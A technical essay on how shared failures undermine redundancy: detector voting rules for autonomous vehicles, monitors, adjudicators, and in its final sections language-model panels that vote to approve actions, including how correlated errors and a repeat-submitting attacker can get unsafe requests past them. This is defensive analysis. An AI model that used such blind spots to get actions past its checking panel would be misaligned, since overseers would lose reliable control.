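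Finally, retraining the camera network makes every figure that involves it out of date. If the engineers have kept the outputs of the lidar network and the radar tracker, they only have to run the new camera network on the old scenes to update those figures. But if developers have since added those scenes to its training data, the new network may pass them and still fail the next time there is fog.

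## How the same shared failures affect different redundancy schemes

Engineers who know how often their elements fail together still can't tell how often the system will fail, because that also depends on the rule that combines the outputs. Invented numbers can isolate the effect of the rule. Suppose three obstacle detectors, A, B and C, meet the same 100,000 hazards, and the car should brake for each one. Each detector silently misses 1,000 hazards, and the misses overlap as follows:

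- All three detectors miss 200 hazards.
- Each pair misses another 100 that the third detector finds.
- Each detector misses another 600 that the other two find.

### The same misses in six schemes

| Scheme | Missed hazards | Missed if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 (A and B) | 300 | 10 |
| 1-out-of-3 | 200 | 0.1 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 500 | About 30 |
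| 2-out-of-2 (A and B) | 1,700 | 1,990 |
| Compared pair (A and B) | 300, plus 1,400 disagreements | 10, plus 1,980 disagreements |
| Standby that takes over only after a crash | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the 1-out-of-2 rule, the car brakes if either detector reports a hazard, so it misses only the 200 + 100 = 300 hazards that both detectors miss. The 2-out-of-3 vote fails when at least two detectors miss a hazard. This happens for the 200 hazards that all three miss, plus 100 for each of the three pairs, for a total of 500. The 2-out-of-2 rule needs both detectors to report the hazard, so it fails when either one misses it, which happens for 1,000 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,700 hazards.

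The overlap affects the 1-out-of-3 rule most, causing 2,000 times as many misses as independent detectors would give. The 2-out-of-3 vote has about 17 times as many. The 2-out-of-2 rule misses slightly fewer hazards than it would with independent detectors, because a hazard that both detectors miss counts only once.

If the detectors were independent, cutting each one's misses tenfold would cut the majority vote's misses about 100-fold, as in Mobileye's argument for voting. But if the overlaps here shrink only in proportion to each detector's misses, the vote's misses fall only tenfold, from 500 to 50.

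A single beta factor describes these detectors badly. B shares 300 of A's 1,000 misses, which suggests a beta factor of 30%. The basic model assumes that a shared cause affects all the detectors, so it predicts about 300 misses for the 1-out-of-3 rule and 315 for the 2-out-of-3 vote, but the actual numbers are 200 and 500.

### Replacing one detector

Suppose the engineers replace C with detector D, which also misses 1,000 hazards but never one that A or B misses. The 1-out-of-3 rule then misses no hazards. The 2-out-of-3 vote still misses 300, because A and B outvote D whenever they both miss a hazard. The pair of A and B also still misses 300.

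Two detectors can do better than three here. A and D miss nothing under a 1-out-of-2 rule, but adding B and switching to a majority vote brings back 300 misses. A team with a really different detector therefore needs either a rule that lets that detector trigger a detection alone or less overlap between the other two detectors' misses.

### Standbys and monitors

A standby protects against crashes only if something detects that the active element has failed. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that the usual standby design relies on the active element to recognise its own failure and hand over. They expect a loss of function to be easier to detect than a wrong output, as it is in conventional systems. An AI element that misses a hazard without recognising its failure therefore never hands over, even if the standby is working.

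A monitor can improve on this. Suppose it catches half of A's misses and hands control to B, and B misses 30% of those hazards, the same share as for A's misses overall. The system then misses the 500 hazards the monitor didn't catch and 150 that B missed, or 650 in total. A perfect monitor would reduce the total to 300, and one that catches nothing would leave it at 1,000. The real result could be worse than 650 if the monitor mostly catches easy cases, which B would also have handled well.

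Fenn and colleagues examine what an aircraft designer would have to prove before relying on such a monitor. The monitor must detect every failure condition of the AI element under all operating conditions, and no failure of the AI element may disable the monitor. They think separating the two can meet the second requirement, but they are unsure whether anyone can show that a monitor meets the first. A single preprocessing fault can also cause errors in both if the monitor receives images that the AI element has already preprocessed, an arrangement that may tempt designers.

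A monitor can instead detect conditions in which the AI element is known to perform badly. Fenn and colleagues suggest using a separate sensor for this, for example one that detects low visibility when a network was trained only on clear images. If 150 of the 200 hazards that all three detectors miss occur in fog, a car that stops driving in fog avoids those 150, whichever rule combines the detectors. The monitor would help only in conditions that the engineers already know are dangerous.

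### When the elements disagree

The compared pair misses 300 hazards and produces 1,400 disagreements. If the car can stop safely, the disagreements are an inconvenience. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its adjudicator has to choose which element to follow.

With only two elements and no other information, an adjudicator that chooses between them does no better than a single detector. If it always follows A, the system misses the 1,000 hazards that A misses. If it picks at random, it gets half of the 1,400 disagreements wrong, so the system misses those 700 hazards plus the 300 that both detectors miss, which is again 1,000. Always following the detector that reports a hazard reduces the misses to 300, but this is the 1-out-of-2 rule, and the car then reacts to false alarms from either detector.

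The effect of a joint failure also depends on whether the elements' wrong answers match. Two misses on a yes-or-no question always match, but distances and lane positions can be wrong in many ways. If A and B measured distance and gave clearly different wrong answers in half of their 300 joint failures, the pair would have 150 undetected failures and 1,550 disagreements. Whether that is an improvement again depends on having a safe state.

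An adjudicator that settles disagreements by following the more confident element can't help when both elements are confidently wrong. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted images of handwritten letters into eight equal groups by how unsure two networks were about them. For networks trained on separate data, the correlation between failures was about 0.27 in the least confident group and close to 1 in the most confident. The confident groups probably contain few failures, so their correlations may rest on a handful of images. Still, agreement between two confident networks is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent ones would be.

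### The cost of false alarms

A rule that misses few hazards usually raises more false alarms. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) describes how one false alarm in perception can trigger an emergency stop, which is dangerous if another car is close behind. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* treats the unnecessary braking or swerving caused by false alarms mainly as a matter of comfort, which seems to understate the danger.

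Suppose the car also meets 1,000,000 harmless situations, and false alarms overlap in the same proportions as misses. Each detector then raises 10,000 false alarms:

| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-3 | 200 | 23,000 |
| 1-out-of-2 (A and B) | 300 | 17,000 |
| 2-out-of-3 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2-out-of-2 (A and B) | 1,700 | 3,000 |

*Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, from Driving Vision News, reports Mobileye's estimate that letting any one of three sensors trigger braking triples unnecessary braking. That is about right if false alarms rarely coincide. Here the factor is 2.3, because a false alarm shared by several detectors causes only one needless stop.

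The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as 60 false alarms, the first three rules in the table do equally well, each causing as much total harm as 35,000 false alarms. For ratios above 60, the 1-out-of-3 rule is best. For ratios between about 2 and 60, the 2-out-of-3 vote is best.

Shared failures affect which rule engineers should choose, as well as how well it works. Engineers who assumed that failures were independent would calculate that the 2-out-of-3 vote remains the best choice until one miss is as bad as 990 false alarms. If one miss were actually as bad as 200 false alarms, they would choose the vote, and the total harm would be 105,000, compared with 63,000 under the 1-out-of-3 rule.

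### Recognition and distance on a self-driving golf cart

Real systems often have redundant elements for several interdependent functions. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case from TIGARS, a research project by British and Japanese organisations. The project's test vehicle was a golf cart intended as a taxi on private land. The paper considers a design in which two image networks recognise objects, while a stereo camera and a lidar measure distance.

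The recognition and distance functions can check each other. If the networks recognise a vehicle, the distance sensors should return a plausible distance, and if the networks recognise nothing, the sensors should return no distance. This could expose a vehicle that both networks miss but the lidar detects. The check is weaker if the networks and the stereo camera use the same lens, because a dirty lens would then affect both, and only the lidar could reveal the error.

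The stereo camera and lidar can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, because there are only two of them. The project therefore trusted the lidar more, as long as the recognition networks had found a vehicle, and used the stereo camera as a checker. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this choice does harm only if the stereo camera is right while the lidar is wrong. If the two sensors failed like detectors A and B, that would happen 700 times in 100,000. Following the lidar would correct none of its 1,000 errors, so the checker would help only if the cart slowed down or stopped when the two disagreed.

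The cart also uses distance measurements only if it has recognised a vehicle, so even accurate distance sensors are little use when recognition fails. In laboratory tests, an earlier recognition network often classified a panel with a printed picture of a car as a bed. A separate lidar safety monitor could override the controls when something came too close, but in the tests the lidar sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or measured its distance poorly.

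When a system needs two functions to both work, it helps if their failures overlap. Suppose the recognition pair and the distance pair each fail on 300 hazards. The cart mishandles 300 hazards if the two pairs fail on the same ones, and 600 if they fail on different ones. Engineers want the elements within each redundant pair to fail on different hazards, but they have no reason to want this of two functions that must both work.

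The cart also had false alarms. Its distance measurements varied between frames, so it sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close. A single brake instruction then made it stop completely before it could accelerate again. The proposed fix was to brake only after several brake instructions in a row. This filters out brief errors, but a calibration error that affects every frame would still stop the cart. Waiting also delays braking for real hazards. At 20 km/h and ten frames a second, two more frames add about 1.1 metres to the stopping distance.

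Retraining one detector can make a redundant pair miss more hazards, even if that detector becomes more accurate. In another TIGARS experiment, further training raised a network's accuracy at classifying computer-network sessions as clean or malicious from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly, and these made up nearly half of its errors. Suppose retraining halved detector A's misses to 500, but detector B also missed 400 of those. The 1-out-of-2 pair would then miss 400 hazards instead of 300. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test whether retraining causes this in a vehicle, but they found no evidence to rule it out.

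### Failures of the adjudicator

The adjudicator can make the whole scheme fail even when every element works. If a voter silently fails on one hazard in 1,000, it can add as many as 100 misses to any row of the first table. That makes little difference to the 500 misses of the 2-out-of-3 vote, but it matters much more for A, B and D under the 1-out-of-3 rule, where the voter causes every remaining miss. The better the elements complement one another, the more reliable the adjudicator has to be.

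Voting on objects also requires software to match detections of the same object before the adjudicator counts votes. If a calibration error places a camera detection and a lidar detection of the same pedestrian two metres apart, the adjudicator may treat them as two objects with one vote each. Under a 2-out-of-3 rule, the vehicle then fails to brake even though two detectors found the pedestrian.

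Some decisions have no natural majority, because three systems might propose turning left, turning right and going straight on. Instead of a vote, Mobileye gives three subsystems different roles. The primary proposes a path, the guardian checks whether it is valid, and the fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. For a yes-or-no decision, this gives the same result as a 2-out-of-3 vote, because when the primary and guardian disagree, the fallback must match one of them. Detectors A, B and C would therefore miss 500 hazards in these roles.

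The design always produces a path, which is an advantage when the car must keep moving. But in Mobileye's description, the guardian checks only the primary's path. If the primary and fallback are both wrong, the guardian can correctly reject the primary's path and still hand control to the fallback's wrong path. In the example, this accounts for 100 of the 500 failures. A guardian that also checked the fallback's path could turn those 100 into safe stops, if the car has somewhere to stop.

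An adjudicator that contains a trained model has its own weaknesses. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov describe a small radio-controlled car with one steering network for straights, another for corners, and a third network that chose between them based on the track. Early tests showed a significant improvement over a single network, but the third network sometimes chose the wrong steering network, an error that more training of the two steering networks would not correct.

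### Voting thresholds for panels of language models

The same arithmetic applies to language models that vote on whether to approve a claim, a program or an action, but the most cautious rule for them is to require every vote for approval, whereas a car is most cautious if one vote is enough to brake. Suppose three models wrongly approve dangerous requests in the same pattern as detectors A, B and C miss hazards. Of 100,000 dangerous requests, 2,300 get through if one approval is enough, 500 if a majority must approve, and 200 if all three must approve.

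Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied how shared errors affect the choice of voting threshold. They had each of 28 language models judge 1,557 items four times, which produced 174,384 votes. The items came from four tasks: checking facts against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from plausible misconceptions.

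Their theoretical model gives each language model a hidden score on every item, with one part that all the models share and one part of its own. In a large panel the individual parts average out, but the shared part remains. If each model is right with probability p, and the correlation between the hidden scores is ρ, a majority vote in an unlimited panel is still wrong with probability:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

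Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If each model is wrong on 20% of items and ρ = 0.6, close to the measured average for open-weight models from different families, the unlimited panel is still wrong on about 14%. Over the middle 90% of the measured correlations, the panel's error rate is between 21% and 90% of a single model's. Adding members cannot remove this remaining error unless they change the correlation.

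This floor may be too optimistic, because it assumes normally distributed scores, as did Chen's prediction for 67 language models, which was too low.

Asking one model several times barely helped. The median correlation between its repeated votes was 1.00, and taking the majority of three votes reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

Li and Hai then tested whether knowing the correlations helps in choosing a threshold. They measured each model's approval rates and the correlations on half of the items, chose a threshold for each panel of three to nine votes, and calculated the loss on the other half. The loss is the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items accepted. The weight κ depends on how common bad items are and how much worse it is to accept a bad item than to reject a good one.

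| How they chose the threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest predicted loss, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest predicted loss, using measured correlations | 50.77 |

About 82% of the improvement came from accounting for costs and individual error rates, and 18% came from accounting for correlations. The correlations mattered more for predicting the loss. Predictions that included them explained 97% of the variation on new items, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence. A team that ignores correlations may therefore choose a reasonable threshold but still misjudge the remaining risk.

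However, Li and Hai tested values of κ only between 0.25 and 4. In the braking example, the 1-out-of-3 rule becomes best at an equivalent weight of 6, but assuming independence puts that threshold at 99. Between those weights, all outside the tested range, assuming independence leads to the serious mistake of choosing the wrong rule. Correlations may therefore matter more when one wrong approval is catastrophic.

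### When unanimity is a warning sign

Li and Hai allow the correlation to differ between good and bad items. This can make a unanimous vote less reassuring than a divided one. Suppose five models each approve good requests 80% of the time, independently. For 20% of bad requests, a shared blind spot makes all five approve. For the other 80%, each model independently approves 5% of the time. With 1,000 good and 1,000 bad requests, the results are:

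| Approvals | Good requests | Bad requests |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 328 | 200 |
| Four of five | 410 | Fewer than 1 |

A unanimously approved request has a 38% chance of being bad, while one with a single dissenting vote is almost certainly good. An ordinary threshold can't use this difference, because a rule that accepts four approvals also accepts five. Unanimous approvals could instead go to a separate check that does not depend on the same models.

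These numbers are exaggerated to make the effect visible. In Li and Hai's measurements, the average correlation between open-weight models from different families was 0.58 for good items and 0.60 for bad ones, although individual pairs differed more. These averages give no reason to distrust unanimity in general, but a team can check its own panel's records for the effect.

### How many votes can support one wrong answer

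A team can't work out a quorum, the number of approvals a system requires, directly from average correlations. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, propose measuring how many votes can go to the same wrong answer. They call a voter "honest" if it follows the voting procedure correctly, even if it is mistaken.

Their method uses five quantities:

- **N** is the number of voters.
- **q** is the quorum.
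- **f** is the largest number of voters that may be malicious or behave arbitrarily.
- **e** is a limit on how many honest voters wrongly approve the same unsafe action. The count exceeds e with no more than a chosen small probability.
- **u** is a similar limit on how many honest votes are unavailable for a safe action, for example because voters reject it or respond too late.

The quorum must then satisfy three conditions:

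- q > f + e, so that an unsafe action can't collect enough approvals.
- q > (N + f)/2, so that two conflicting decisions can't both pass.
- q ≤ N − f − u, so that a safe action can still pass.

He and Yu illustrate this with two invented committees of seven, each with at most one malicious member:

| | Seven copies of one model | Models from three families |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong approvals, e | 5 | 2 |
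| Unusable votes, u | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest safe quorum | 7 | 5 |
| Largest workable quorum | 4 | 5 |

The identical committee has no workable quorum, while the mixed one works with a quorum of exactly five. The example does not isolate the effect of shared wrong approvals, because even if e were zero, the identical committee would need a quorum of five to prevent conflicting decisions and only four votes would be reliably available.

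The three models that share failures like A, B and C show the effect more clearly. Assume that none is malicious and that the other two conditions hold. At least two models wrongly approve 0.5% of dangerous requests, and all three approve 0.2%. The quorum then depends on the risk that the team will accept:

| Accepted share of dangerous requests | Quorum needed | Quorum if errors were independent |
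|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1% | None is enough | 2 |

At an accepted risk of 0.1%, the team can no longer require more votes, so it has to change the models or add another kind of check. Adding copies of the same models would not help either. As He and Yu prove, if a shared cause makes a quorum of copies approve an unsafe action, the system's failure probability is at least the probability of that cause.

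He and Yu report no measurements from real committees. They suggest that a measurement should typically expire after 30 days, and earlier if any model, document source or tool changes. Even a current measurement does not protect against an attacker who keeps submitting a request that all three models wrongly approve.
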